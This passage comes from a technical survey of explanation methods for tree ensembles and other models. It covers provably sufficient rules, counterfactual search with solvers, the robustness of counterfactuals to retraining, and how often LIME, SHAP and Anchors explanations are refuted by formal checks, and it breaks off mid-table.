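To check that a rule is sufficient for a decision tree's prediction, we only have to confirm that it contradicts every path to a different prediction. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows how to list all the contrastive explanations of a tree's prediction in polynomial time. In *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025) prove that polynomial time is also enough to decide whether two trees always agree, and whether the known features already settle a prediction when others are missing. However, a tree can have exponentially many minimal sufficient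 rules, so listing them all may be impractical.

Sufficient rules are also easy to prove for models whose output never falls as a feature increases, such as the grading formula. Checking whether a set of fixed features is sufficient takes two runs of the model, one with all the free features at their lowest values and one with them at their highest. If the two predictions match, every combination in between gives the same prediction.

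An ensemble is harder to check because every input reaches one leaf in each tree, so the search for an exception has to consider combinations of leaves. Fifty trees with eight leaves each have about 10⁴⁵ combinations, although many are impossible because their conditions contradict each other. Even finding one explanation is NP-hard for boosted trees. The deletion algorithm needs only one check per feature, but finding a smallest explanation can take exponentially many checks.

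Ignatiev and colleagues measured the practical cost on boosted models with 50 trees per class, each up to three questions deep. They began with Anchors rules that had turned out to be wrong and tested those rules' features last, to keep as many of them as possible. The average times for the repairs, and the average lengths of the proved explanations, were:

| Dataset | Features | Length, deletion | Time, deletion | Length, smallest | Time, smallest |
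|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 9 | 1.4 | 0.2 s | 1.4 | 0.4 s |
| COMPAS | 11 | 4.4 | 0.1 s | 3.6 | 0.2 s |
| Income | 12 | 4.2 | 0.4 s | 3.9 | 1.6 s |
| Reoffending | 15 | 6.0 | 0.3 s | 5.5 | 1.2 s |
| German credit | 21 | 9.0 | 8.3 s | 6.3 | 63 s |

For most of these datasets, a proof takes about as long as a LIME explanation. *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles* later sped up the checks by turning them into an optimisation problem. Its method calculates the most by which each rival class's score could exceed the predicted class's score. If this maximum is negative for every rival, the guarantee holds. For the six-condition pit viper rule, the closest rival is "mammal", whose score is always at least 0.0092 lower.

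Explaining image predictions is still slow. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and nine rival digits, so explaining one prediction can take about 7,000 of these calculations. In *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles*, Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2026) report an average of over 3,000 seconds per image for tree ensembles. They suggest using a weighted sum of separately learned rules instead. With a faster encoding, explanations took about 1,000 seconds for the more accurate of these models and 25 seconds for the less accurate ones. An organisation that has to justify every decision could reasonably consider explanation time when it chooses a model.

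*Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (Takemura, Otani and Inoue, 2026) describes trees and forests in a language where a user states what counts as an explanation and a solver finds all the solutions. This makes it easier to add preferences about which explanations to return. Across 20 datasets, the approach did best at listing "majority" explanations, which fix enough features that more than half of the trees are each certain to vote for the prediction. These explanations are sufficient but can be longer than necessary, because the trees that make up the majority could differ from input to input. The approach was too slow on large forests.

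Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, first convert the whole forest into a logical circuit by sorting the trees' votes. For two votes, "or" gives the larger and "and" gives the smaller, so a network of these operations can put all the votes in order. The middle output then shows whether at least half of the trees voted yes. Building a suitable circuit takes more computation than finding a single explanation with a solver, and solvers can handle forests with more trees. Once built, though, the circuit can be used to list all the abductive and contrastive explanations of a decision, and all the shortest ways to reverse it.

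For neural networks, researchers usually prove a weaker guarantee. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) lets the free features vary only within a set radius of their original values. This makes the proof feasible, but what counts as sufficient then depends on the radius. In the example rule, changing each feature of (0.6, 0.1, 0.4) by less than 0.5 can't turn the output into a 1, so with a radius below 0.5 the empty set counts as a sufficient explanation. *FAME* (2026) reports smaller explanations and shorter run times than an earlier method on medium-sized and large networks, partly because it doesn't have to test features one by one. Its explanations can include unnecessary features, but it provides a way to measure how many in the worst case.

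### Guaranteeing the confidence too

An abductive explanation guarantees the predicted class but not the size of its lead over the next class. The pit viper's reptile score leads by 0.083, but the lead can be as small as 0.009 for other animals that satisfy the six-condition rule.

In *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) calculate the lowest confidence a model could have on any input covered by an explanation. They also change the deletion algorithm to remove a feature only if this confidence stays above a level the user chooses. In tests on two-class boosted trees, ordinary explanations often guaranteed much less confidence than the model had in its prediction for the instance itself. Explanations had to be only slightly longer to raise the guarantee.

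The pit viper example doesn't need an extra condition. Replacing "has a tail" with "venomous" gives a rule that guarantees a lead of at least 0.021, so anyone who requires a lead of 0.02 would get that version, whatever the order of testing.

### Many valid explanations

A common complaint is that a single decision can have too many correct explanations. Suppose a model approves an application if it includes at least one of two documents in each of 20 categories, and an applicant has supplied all 40. Any choice of one document per category guarantees approval, so there are more than a million abductive explanations.

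Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2025), in *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, reply that people usually want only one explanation, and that it should be the one with the greatest coverage. They show how to find it for tree ensembles. For the example instance, it is "x2 < 0.6". This rule suits a reader who wants to know about other cases, but not an applicant who plans to appeal, because it leaves out x1.

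Contrastive explanations are often a better summary. The applicant with 40 documents has only 20 contrastive explanations, one for each category. For the example applicant, a single contrastive explanation shows that both x1 and x2 are obstacles.

Another option is to combine all the abductive explanations into one formula. Ji and Darwiche give the example of Susan, a patient whom a model classifies as susceptible to a disease. She is over 55, has blood type A and is overweight. Her age and blood type together guarantee the prediction, and so do her age and weight. The combined formula is "over 55, and either blood type A or overweight", which is hardly longer than either explanation alone. For the pit viper, the formula is the five shared conditions plus "either a tail or venom".

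### Long explanations

Explanations for the German credit model use an average of nine conditions out of 21 features, which is a lot to read. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) acknowledges that abductive explanations can be much larger than a person can take in. Using the smallest explanations helps somewhat, but even these averaged more than six conditions on that dataset.

Probabilistic explanations are shorter because they allow a small chance of a different prediction. At (0.4, 0.8, 0.4), where the example rule returns 1, a strict guarantee requires fixing all three features. Fixing only x1 and x2 gives the same output for 80% of inputs, which may be good enough for some readers. Anchors makes the same trade-off but estimates the percentage by sampling, whereas the proof-based version must calculate it from the model and an assumed distribution of inputs.

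The simple deletion algorithm can also keep unnecessary features when a rule only has to hold with a given probability, because fixing another feature can lower that probability. For the instance (0.6, 0.1, 0.4), the output is 0 for 84% of all inputs but for only 80% of those with x3 = 0.4. With a target of 82%, the empty set is therefore sufficient, but the algorithm returns x2. After deleting x1, it keeps x2 because x3 alone falls short of the target, and then it deletes x3. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) develops a duality for the probabilistic case, in which the counterpart of an explanation is a set of features whose change alters the class with more than a given probability.

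### Impossible inputs

The strict guarantee covers every combination of feature values, including impossible ones, which can make explanations longer than necessary. The pit viper rule requires a backbone and the absence of six legs, but no real animal with a backbone has six legs. If the user adds this fact as another constraint, the solver excludes six-legged vertebrates, and the rule no longer needs the condition on legs.

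Background knowledge can also produce explanations that cite features the model ignores. The example rule doesn't use x4, the copy of x1 from the section on Shapley values. But if the solver is given the constraint that the two are equal, x4 = 0.6 guarantees an output of 0 and becomes an abductive explanation. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) compares explanations by coverage to remove superfluous and redundant ones, and keeps only one from each group that covers the same possible inputs. However, the explanations based on x1 and x4 have identical coverage, so this criterion gives no reason to prefer the feature that the model uses.

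An auditor should therefore leave such constraints out and accept longer explanations. For an applicant who wants a short and true reason, including them is better, provided the explanation lists the assumptions. If a constraint is wrong, the guarantee doesn't hold for inputs that violate it.

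## Showing what would change the decision

The contrastive explanation {x1, x2} shows a rejected applicant which features prevent acceptance, but not what values those features need. A counterfactual gives those values. The nearest counterfactual for the instance (0.6, 0.1, 0.4) is (0.5, 0.6, 0.4), at a straight-line distance of √(0.1² + 0.5²), or about 0.51.

### The search as an optimisation problem

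Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, write the general problem roughly as follows, where x̂ is the original instance:

> minimise cost(x, x̂), subject to: the model gives x the desired output, and x is plausible and actionable

"Plausible" means that x resembles real cases, and "actionable" means that the person could get from x̂ to x.

For a single rule, the closest accepted input is easy to find because the accepted inputs fill a box, and each feature can be handled separately. A value inside the box's range stays where it is, and a value outside moves to the nearest edge. For a single tree, one can repeat this for every leaf with the desired output and keep the closest result. In *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests*, Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2023) explain why this becomes impractical for forests,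 where the search again has to consider combinations of leaves. The problem is NP-hard, and in their counts the number of separate regions passed a million with just a handful of trees.

Wachter and colleagues searched for counterfactuals by gradient descent on the sum of two penalties, one for having the wrong output and one for distance from the original input. On a tree, the first penalty is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient usually comes only from the distance penalty, and following it leads back to the original input.

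*FOCUS* (Lucic and Haned, 2019) gets around this by replacing every split with a sigmoid, as in the smoothed version of the example rule. The search follows the slopes of the smoothed model, but each candidate is checked against the original model. At a steepness of 20, the largest slope at our instance was about 0.0001, so a distance penalty any steeper than that keeps the search near its starting point. A gentler sigmoid has larger slopes but matches the original model less closely. In the paper's experiments, the smoothed models agreed with the originals on as few as 70% of instances.

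After tuning, FOCUS found a valid counterfactual for every instance. Lucic and Haned compared it with feature tweaking, an older heuristic that looks for the smallest change that flips one tree's prediction and then checks whether the ensemble's prediction flips too. FOCUS's counterfactuals were closer to the original instances on average in 20 of 36 settings and farther away in 8. Feature tweaking usually did better on single trees, where flipping one tree is enough.

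### Exact and approximate answers

Parmentier and Vidal's method, OCEAN, describes each tree's branches with yes-or-no variables and passes the problem to a mixed-integer solver, which returns a counterfactual and a proof that nothing closer exists. On forests of 100 trees this took between 0.5 and 3 seconds on average. Feature tweaking gave answers 1.4 to 31.7 times as far away on six datasets and found no valid answer at all on the other two. An applicant who follows such an answer might do several times more than the model requires. (Solver-based searches also exist for rule lists, decision sets and single trees, according to *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025).)

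*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine et al., 2026) replaces exact feature values with the intervals between neighbouring thresholds. This loses nothing, because the model treats all values within an interval alike. The example rule has one threshold per feature, so there are only eight combinations. On forests that average the trees' confidence scores, the paper's solver had median times of 1.4 to 11.6 seconds across ten datasets, compared with 5.8 to 61.9 seconds for OCEAN. Most of the gain came from faster setup, since the solving times were very similar. On forests where each tree casts a single vote, a third approach based on logical satisfiability was usually fastest.

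All of these methods start from scratch for each person. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026), in *Counterfactual Maps*, instead divide the whole input space into boxes once, then look up the nearest box with the desired output. The table gives their results for forests of 100 trees. LIRE is Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada's method, which searches only the regions that contain real data points.

| Dataset | OCEAN, 1,000 answers | Map, preparation | Map, 1,000 answers | LIRE, distance relative to nearest | Feature tweaking, failures |
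|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1,143 s | 557 s | 45 s | 2.3 | 93% |
| COMPAS | 619 s | 0.2 s | 1.4 s | 1.1 | 41% |
| FICO (credit) | 1,273 s | 0.9 s | 18 s | 1.3 | 63% |
| Diabetes | 42,983 s | 467 s | 32 s | 2.4 | 79% |
| Seeds | 5,069 s | 120 s | 8.5 s | 3.4 | 79% |

On these numbers, preparing a map saves time overall after about 500 explanations on the breast cancer data, but after only 11 on the diabetes data. Preparation becomes slow for large forests, taking almost two hours with 1,000 deep trees on the breast cancer data. A version that stops after a million boxes took three minutes and still proved every answer optimal.

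LIRE always returns a valid answer, and it took between half a second and 24 seconds per thousand. It is a reasonable choice when speed matters more than finding the closest possible counterfactual, and Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada argue that staying near real data also makes its answers more realistic. *Interpretable Model-Aware Counterfactual Explanations for Random Forest* (2025) also uses the forest's structure. It finds a counterfactual using the forest's measure of similarity, then scores features by the partitions that the change crosses.

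I'd be careful with the exact size of the heuristics' errors, though.

On COMPAS, feature tweaking's answers were 4.5 times too far away in the 2021 comparison. But in the 2026 comparison, which used different software, its valid answers were almost optimal.

### What counts as the smallest change

The nearest input depends on how you measure distance. Suppose the example model also returned 1 whenever x3 is at least 0.95. The applicant could then gain acceptance either by changing x1 and x2 as before or by raising x3 alone from 0.4 to 0.95.

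| Measure | Change x1 and x2 | Change x3 | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | 0.51 | 0.55 | change x1 and x2 |
| Sum of the changes | 0.60 | 0.55 | change x3 |
| Number of features changed | 2 | 1 | change x3 |

How hard a change is depends on what the features are and who has to change them, so none of these measures is the correct one. Most of the exact methods accept a separate weight for each feature, and OCEAN can also weight increases and decreases differently.

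Some changes are impossible. Parmentier and Vidal show how to fix a feature, let it move in only one direction, or link it to others. In their experiments, age could not fall and sex could not change. If x1 in the original example rule were age, the applicant would have no feasible counterfactual, because x1 = 0.6 guarantees a rejection. That reason is worth telling the applicant, but a search that returns only "no solution" leaves it out. Lucic and Haned prefer to let the search change any feature, since a person may want to contest the use of age even though nobody can change their age.

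A counterfactual can also be a combination of values that hardly ever occurs. To prevent this, OCEAN can use an isolation forest, a set of random trees that separates unusual cases from the rest after only a few splits. The solver then rejects any answer that is too easy to separate. On German credit data, only 25% of the nearest counterfactuals passed this test, and requiring all of them to pass raised the average distance from the original case from 0.09 to 1.13. On two of the eight datasets, all the nearest counterfactuals passed. The results depend on the set-up. On the credit-card data, none of the nearest counterfactuals passed in 2021, but 70% did in the 2026 comparison of solvers by Khouna and colleagues.

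### Advice that expires

The nearest counterfactual is at the edge of the accepted region. If the bank raises the threshold for x2 from 0.6 to 0.62 while the applicant is working towards (0.5, 0.6, 0.4), it will refuse the loan again.

Even retraining on identical data can invalidate a counterfactual. Forel, Parmentier and Vidal (2022), in *Don't Explain Noise*, trained pairs of random forests that differed only in their random choices, and tested whether the nearest counterfactuals for one forest worked on the other. The share that did ranged from 17% on spam data to 92% on COMPAS, and was below 50% on five of the eight datasets. The nearest counterfactual tends to have the votes of barely half the trees, so a new set of trees could easily classify it differently, and using more trees didn't help.

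Their remedy is to require a larger majority. If about 58% of the trees would vote to accept a point, a new forest of 100 trees has about a 95% chance of accepting it. Such thresholds worked on seven of the eight datasets and increased the distance only slightly. The spam data needed an extra margin because the trained forest's votes only estimate how new trees would vote.

Boosted trees have a similar problem. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles* (Dutta, Long and colleagues, 2022) reports that when one case was removed from the German credit data and the model was retrained, between 73% and 92% of the counterfactuals remained valid, depending on the method that produced them. The paper's method, RobX, samples points around a counterfactual and computes the average of the model's outputs there minus their standard deviation. If the result is too low, RobX moves the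 counterfactual towards a more stable case in the data.

The example rule outputs 1 for about a quarter of the points close to (0.5, 0.6, 0.4), so the stability of that point is 0.25 − 0.43 = −0.18. With a typical sampling distance of 0.05 per feature, (0.4, 0.7, 0.4) has a stability of 0.75. This safer target is farther from the applicant, at a distance of 0.63 instead of 0.51.

It isn't clear how far RobX's protection extends. Dutta and colleagues report nearly 100% validity after retraining, but Forel and colleagues found that it did not give robust answers for random forests on the spam data, the only dataset on which they tried it. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) tested six robust methods on neural networks against eight kinds of model change, and RobX never fell below 99.4% validity. That result may not carry over to trees, but the paper's more general finding,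 that protection against one kind of change may not help with another, probably does. On breast cancer data, one method's counterfactuals survived small random changes to the network's parameters 94% of the time, but survived retraining from a new random start only 11% of the time. A lender should therefore test its advice against the kinds of updates it makes to its own model.

Some model updates should invalidate old advice. Dutta and colleagues accept that if the economy changes and the lending model changes with it, the old advice may rightly lapse. They also consider having the lender honour its past advice, but object that two nearly identical applicants could then get different decisions. Another option is to give the applicant a range with some margin, such as "x1 below 0.45 and x2 above 0.65". *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes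 work on computing whole regions of counterfactuals.

### Business rules on top of learned scores

In the phone company's system from the first section, some of the conditions apply to a customer's details and others to scores from learned models. Lopardo and colleagues designed SMACE for such systems. It treats the rule as known and each learned model as a black box, and produces one score per input feature:

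1. Run the learned models on the instance, and rescale every feature and every model output to run from 0 to 1 over the training data.
2. Score each condition by closeness to its threshold. A condition that holds gets 1 minus the distance, and one that fails gets the same number with a minus sign.
3. Attribute each model's output to its inputs, by default with SHAP. Drop the signs and divide by the total, so that the shares for each model add up to 1.
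4. Add each feature's own condition score to its share of the condition scores of the models that use it.

In symbols, where r is a condition score and s is a share, the score of feature j is

> ej = rj + Σm rm × sj(m)

The example rule contains no learned models, so only the second step matters. It gives the scores of −0.9, −0.5 and 0.8 from the section on Shapley values. Under this formula, a feature's score jumps from 1 to −1 as it crosses its threshold, then shrinks towards zero as the feature gets further from passing. Because of the rescaling, one extreme value in the training data can make every other distance look small.

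### A rule with two linear models

Lopardo and colleagues also explain the same instance under a rule that uses two linear models, m1 = x2 + 2x3 and m2 = 700x1 − 500x2 + 1000x3:

> output 1 if x1 ≤ 0.5 and x2 ≥ 0.6 and m1 ≥ 1 and m2 ≤ 600, otherwise 0

All four conditions fail at (0.6, 0.1, 0.4). If we rescale m1 and m2 by their full possible ranges, the condition scores are:

| Condition | Value | Rescaled distance | Score |
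|---|---|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.10 | −0.90 |
| x2 ≥ 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| m1 ≥ 1 | 0.9 | 0.03 | −0.97 |
| m2 ≤ 600 | 770 | 0.08 | −0.92 |

SHAP attributes 67% of m1 to x2 and 33% to x3. For m2, the shares are 19% for x1, 54% for x2 and 27% for x3. The rule has no separate condition on x3, so its score is 0.33 × (−0.97) + 0.27 × (−0.92), or about −0.57. The published scores differ slightly from this calculation, mainly because the software worked from 1,000 random points:

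| Feature | SMACE, by hand | SMACE, published | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0.6 | −1.07 | −1.03 | −0.08 | −0.19 |
| x2 = 0.1 | −1.64 | −1.73 | −0.08 | −0.19 |
| x3 = 0.4 | −0.57 | −0.54 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

SHAP and LIME tie x1 and x2 again, for the reasons given earlier. The disagreement about x3 is more interesting. Lopardo and colleagues call SMACE's negative sign correct because x3 contributes a lot to m2, and m2 fails its condition. But x3 is below its average of 0.5, which lowers m2 and helps meet that condition. SMACE can't account for this because its third step drops the signs.

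The applicant doesn't need to change x3 either. At (0.5, 0.6, 0.4), m1 is 1.4 and m2 is 450, so all four conditions hold. An x3 of 0.4 is enough for both models to pass whenever x1 and x2 meet their own conditions. Learning only that x3 is 0.4 raises the chance of acceptance from about 14% to 20%, which is why SHAP gives it a small positive score. SMACE's negative score correctly reflects that x3 feeds into two failed conditions, but it is a poor guide to what the applicant should do.

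### Three tests of SMACE

Lopardo and colleagues then tested whether the features with negative scores are the ones to change. They took 100 rejected cases from each of three systems, replaced the negatively scored features with random values centred on the originals, and measured how often the decision changed.

| System | Learned models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer treatment | one, for the risk of malignancy | SMACE better than SHAP and LIME |
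| Fraud detection | one, for the risk of fraud | SMACE level with SHAP |
| Customer retention | two, for the risk of leaving and lifetime revenue | error bars of all three overlap |

The cancer treatment result is evidence in SMACE's favour, but there are reasons to discount it. Although the main text describes the cases as random, according to the supplement they were the 100 closest to the decision boundary, where small changes are most likely to succeed. SMACE may also have had more features to change, because when a learned model fails its condition, every input that contributes to it gets a negative share, even one that helped.

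The comparison on the example rule is even weaker evidence. Lopardo and colleagues require that features closer to their thresholds get more credit, and SMACE meets this requirement by construction because its formula measures closeness to the threshold.

SMACE also requires every condition in the rule to compare a single number with a threshold, so it can't handle conditions such as "x1 ≥ x2" or "the customer rents". The learned models can use categories as inputs, but not each other's outputs.

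A counterfactual for the whole system shows a customer how to get a different decision more directly than a list of failed conditions does. In the example with two linear models, the list would name four problems, although changing two inputs fixes all of them. Both models in the retention system are boosted trees, so an exact solver could in principle handle them together with the rule by adding the rule's thresholds as further constraints. The company may also need the list because, unlike the customer, it can change the policy.

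## Checking an explanation against the model

A solver that can prove a sufficient rule can also test an explanation that came from somewhere else, such as LIME, SHAP or Anchors. The check treats the features listed in the explanation as a rule. It asks the solver for an input that has the same values for those features but gets a different prediction. Ignatiev and colleagues, in their 2019 work on boosted trees, distinguish three results:

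1. The solver finds an exception, so the list doesn't guarantee the prediction. To repair it, they run the deletion algorithm and test the listed features last.
2. No exception exists, but the list is longer than necessary. Running the deletion algorithm on the list alone shortens it.
3. No exception exists and every feature is needed. The list is already an abductive explanation.

Under the example rule, (0.4, 0.55, 0.4) gets a 0 only because x2 is below 0.6. With four bins, LIME gives x1 the largest score. The solver finds a counterexample, (0.4, 0.8, 0.4), to the claim that x1 = 0.4 guarantees a 0, and the repair leaves only x2 in the explanation. At (0.51, 0.60, 0.20), LIME gives x1 and x3 the two largest scores. This pair passes the check because x1 = 0.51 guarantees a 0 by itself. The shortening step then removes x3, which already met its condition.

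Checking an explanation of an additive model doesn't require a solver, because the worst value of each feature the explanation leaves free doesn't depend on the others. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) uses a model that guesses from four radio stations whether a listener is young. For one listener, "young" leads by 2.56 in log-odds. The least favourable answers about the third and fourth stations would reduce that lead by 0 and 2.49, leaving 0.07, so the listener's answers about the first two stations guarantee the prediction.

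### The toad and the chicken

The Anchors rule for the pit viper predicted "reptile" for any animal with no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. The toad that refutes the rule is in the dataset, so nobody can dismiss it as an impossible input.

A chicken is another counterexample to the rule. It meets all four conditions, but because it has feathers, the model gives "bird" the highest of the seven scores, 0.2853. The rule leaves five of the model's seven questions open, so it covers 32 combinations of answers. The model predicts "reptile" for only three of them, so the rule fails for the other 29. Many of those 29 describe no real animal, but some describe common ones, such as birds and toads.

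### Results on five datasets

Ignatiev and colleagues ran the check on every distinct instance in five datasets, between 778 and 5,579 per dataset. The table gives the share of explanations with each result.

| Dataset | Anchors, refuted | Anchors, too long | Anchors, exact | LIME, refuted | LIME, too long | LIME, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% | 24.0% | 0.4% | 75.6% |
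| Income | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% | 61.3% | 7.9% | 30.8% |
| COMPAS | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% | 71.9% | 20.6% | 7.5% |
| Reoffending | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 94.1% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| German credit | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 85.3% | 14.6% | 0.1% |

The differences between datasets mostly reflect how many features a guarantee needs. The next table gives the average length of the Anchors rules before and after repair or shortening, and the average times in seconds.

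| Dataset | Length, Anchors | Length, proved | Time, Anchors | Time, LIME | Time, check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Income | 2.8 | 4.2 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| COMPAS | 2.2 | 4.4 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| Reoffending | 3.3 | 6.0 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| German credit | 2.2 | 9.0 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 1.33 |

The solver refutes more of the Anchors rules the further they fall short of the proved length, and this ordering holds across all five datasets. On four of the five, checking an explanation takes less time than producing it.

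LIME scores every feature, so Ignatiev and colleagues had to choose how many to include in the rule. They used the number in a proved explanation for the same instance. This probably helped LIME, since it had longer rules and fewer refutations than Anchors on four datasets. On the loan data, where the rules were almost equal in length, LIME had eight times as many refutations as Anchors.

### How much a refutation matters

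The test is very strict because one exception anywhere in the input space counts as a failure. The solver refutes even "x2 < 0.68", which meets the 95% target used by Anchors. LIME's feature lists aren't meant to be sufficient for the prediction, so a refuted list can still be a fair summary of average effects. I read the table as evidence against the common practice of treating the top few features as the reasons that determined the model's output.

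Marques-Silva and colleagues suggest a less strict check. They list all the abductive explanations of a prediction, count how often each feature value appears in them, and see whether the tool's features are among the most common. On the income and spam data, both Anchors and SHAP usually overlapped well with the common features, but Anchors had no overlap in over 2,000 cases. A lack of overlap is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove an error, because an Anchors rule can be sufficient even if its features appear in few other explanations.

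### Counting the exceptions

Refuting a rule doesn't show how often it fails. *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues) measured this for Anchors. It encoded the model and the rule as one logical formula and counted the formula's solutions to get the rule's precision, giving equal weight to every combination of feature values.

Exact counting is too slow even for small models, so the study used an approximate counter. It adds random constraints that divide the solutions into small groups of similar size, counts the solutions in one group, and multiplies by the number of groups. The models were binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all 1 or −1, which makes them easy to encode as logical formulas.

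For 300 instances per dataset, Anchors reported an average precision of over 99%. The counted precision was lower by:

| Dataset | All inputs | Nearby inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 13 points | 8 points |
| Reoffending | 25 points | 21 points |
| Income | 34 points | 20 points |

"Nearby" inputs satisfy the rule and differ from the instance in at most half of the remaining features. On the income data, the typical rule failed for about a third of all the inputs it covered and a fifth of the nearby ones.

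Both sets of numbers can be correct, though, because Anchors fills in the remaining features from real data, while the counter weights all combinations equally, including ones that never occur. Precision on real cases matters more to a reader who wants to apply the rule to actual people. Whether 65% is good also depends on how often the network gives the same prediction without the rule.

You can run a similar test without a solver. Narodytska and colleagues note that random sampling measures precision efficiently when any combination of values is allowed. Their counter becomes useful when the inputs also have to satisfy other constraints.

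### Ruling out impossible inputs

The obvious objection to a refutation is that the exception could never happen. *Hard to Explain* (2024) addresses this in its definitions by counting a changed prediction only if the altered input passes a test for belonging to the real distribution. In practice, such a test is hard to get.

In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) learned if-then facts from the training data, such as "if a person's relationship is 'husband', the person is married". They kept a fact only if no training case broke it, and found about 2,000 facts per dataset. The solver had to respect all of these facts when it looked for exceptions to an explanation.

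The experiments used 24 datasets, most of them in several versions with numerical features cut into four, five or six intervals, for 62 versions in total. The table shows the average percentage of explanations that passed, first without the facts and then with them.

| Method | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarized networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6 → 31 | 38 → 61 | 8 → 48 |
| SHAP | 49 → 92 | 73 → 94 | 59 → 95 |
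| Anchors | 24 → 74 | 14 → 73 | 7 → 70 |

Without the facts, the solver refuted 86% of the Anchors rules for boosted trees, compared with an average of 73% across the five datasets in 2019. The earlier result therefore also holds for many more datasets and two other kinds of model. But most of those refutations relied on inputs that the facts exclude. With the facts, the solver still refuted a little over a quarter of the Anchors rules.

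SHAP's high pass rate is less impressive than it looks, because Yu and colleagues built the rules for LIME and SHAP from every feature whose score supported the prediction, and long rules pass more easily. Most of the passing explanations from all three tools were much longer than necessary.

The facts may also be wrong. On average they held for over 99% of unseen cases, but with 2,000 facts, a possible person could easily break at least one. If the solver excludes that person, it may accept a rule that fails for them. The percentages calculated without the facts are lower limits on how many explanations hold for all possible inputs, while those calculated with the facts could be too high, or too low if the facts don't exclude every impossible input.

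Impossible inputs also affect claims about what would change a decision. Yu and colleagues describe a small decision list that predicts a high income for married people and a low one for unmarried men who aren't husbands. For a separated man whose relationship is "not in family", changing only his marital status to "married" changes the output. But one of the facts is that every man in that relationship category is separated, so a realistic change has to alter the relationship as well. For boosted trees on the income data, adding the facts increased the smallest contrastive explanation from an average of 1.1 features to 2.1 and reduced the smallest abductive explanation from an average of 5.0 to 2.8.

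### Benchmarks with known answers

Solvers test guarantees. To test feature scores, researchers often create data for which they know which features matter. The best-known example for non-linear problems is by Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*. Their images are 64 by 64 pixels and contain shapes made of four blocks, like Tetris pieces, on a noisy background. There are four tasks:

- **Linear:** the image has a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, added to the background.
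- **Multiplicative:** the shapes are the same, but they scale the background instead of adding to it.
- **Moving:** the T or L can be anywhere in the image, in any of four rotations.
- **Exclusive-or:** both shapes are always present, each either lighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match.

Each task comes with three backgrounds (plain noise, smoothed noise and photographs), with 40,000 images for each combination of task and background. Clark and colleagues trained a linear model for the linear task and two kinds of neural network for all four tasks. They compared 16 explanation methods with four baselines that don't use the model, including an edge detector. One of their measures is the share of the total score that falls on the shapes.

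No method was best overall. On smoothed noise, the edge detector beat nearly all the methods on the moving and exclusive-or tasks. The networks' accuracy there was between 99.5% and 100%, so they had clearly learned to find the shapes. Two networks with similar accuracy could also have very different explanations for the same image.

The explanations may not have been wrong about the networks, because the benchmark defines the right answer from the data. Suppose one pixel contains the shape plus some background brightness, and a neighbouring pixel contains only the same brightness. A good model subtracts the second pixel from the first. The model therefore uses the second pixel, but Clark and colleagues count any score it gets as an error because that pixel alone has no relationship with the class. Smoothed noise, which creates many such pixels, lowered the methods' results in most cases.

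Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, make this distinction and choose truth about the model. They remove one component of the input, such as a bird's wings, and define its true importance as the resulting change in the model's output. They tested nine methods on images, tables and time series and report significant limitations. But their definition has the redundancy problem described in the section on gradients. At (0.6, 0.1, 0.4), it gives every feature of the example rule a true importance of 0.

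Other benchmarks use still other definitions. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides hand-built models and calculates the true scores relative to a baseline input. In *AGOP-IxG* (2026), the truth for non-linear tasks is the slope of the function that generated the data, multiplied by the input. Applied to the example rule at the same instance, the four definitions give:

| Benchmark | What counts as true importance | Result for x1, x2, x3 |
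|---|---|---|
| XAI-TRIS | relationship with the label | all three matter |
| Miró-Nicolau and colleagues | effect of removing one component | 0, 0, 0 |
| XAI-Units | contribution relative to a baseline | depends on the baseline |
| AGOP-IxG | slope times input | 0, 0, 0 |

None of them gives the answer "x1 and x2 but not x3", which is the correct answer for someone who wants to know what guaranteed the output. A high benchmark score is therefore relevant only if the benchmark's definition matches the reader's question.

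### Explaining the wrong model

All of these checks require access to the model that made the decision. If that model is secret or hard to explain, people sometimes explain another model that makes similar predictions. Both sides in the COMPAS dispute had to do this.

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, measured how much the choice of model matters. The study trained three kinds of boosted trees, a random forest and a logistic regression on 24 datasets. It then took the test cases on which all five models agreed, about 68% of the total, and compared the models' SHAP rankings in pairs. In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5. (A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship.)

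| Pair of models | Average correlation |
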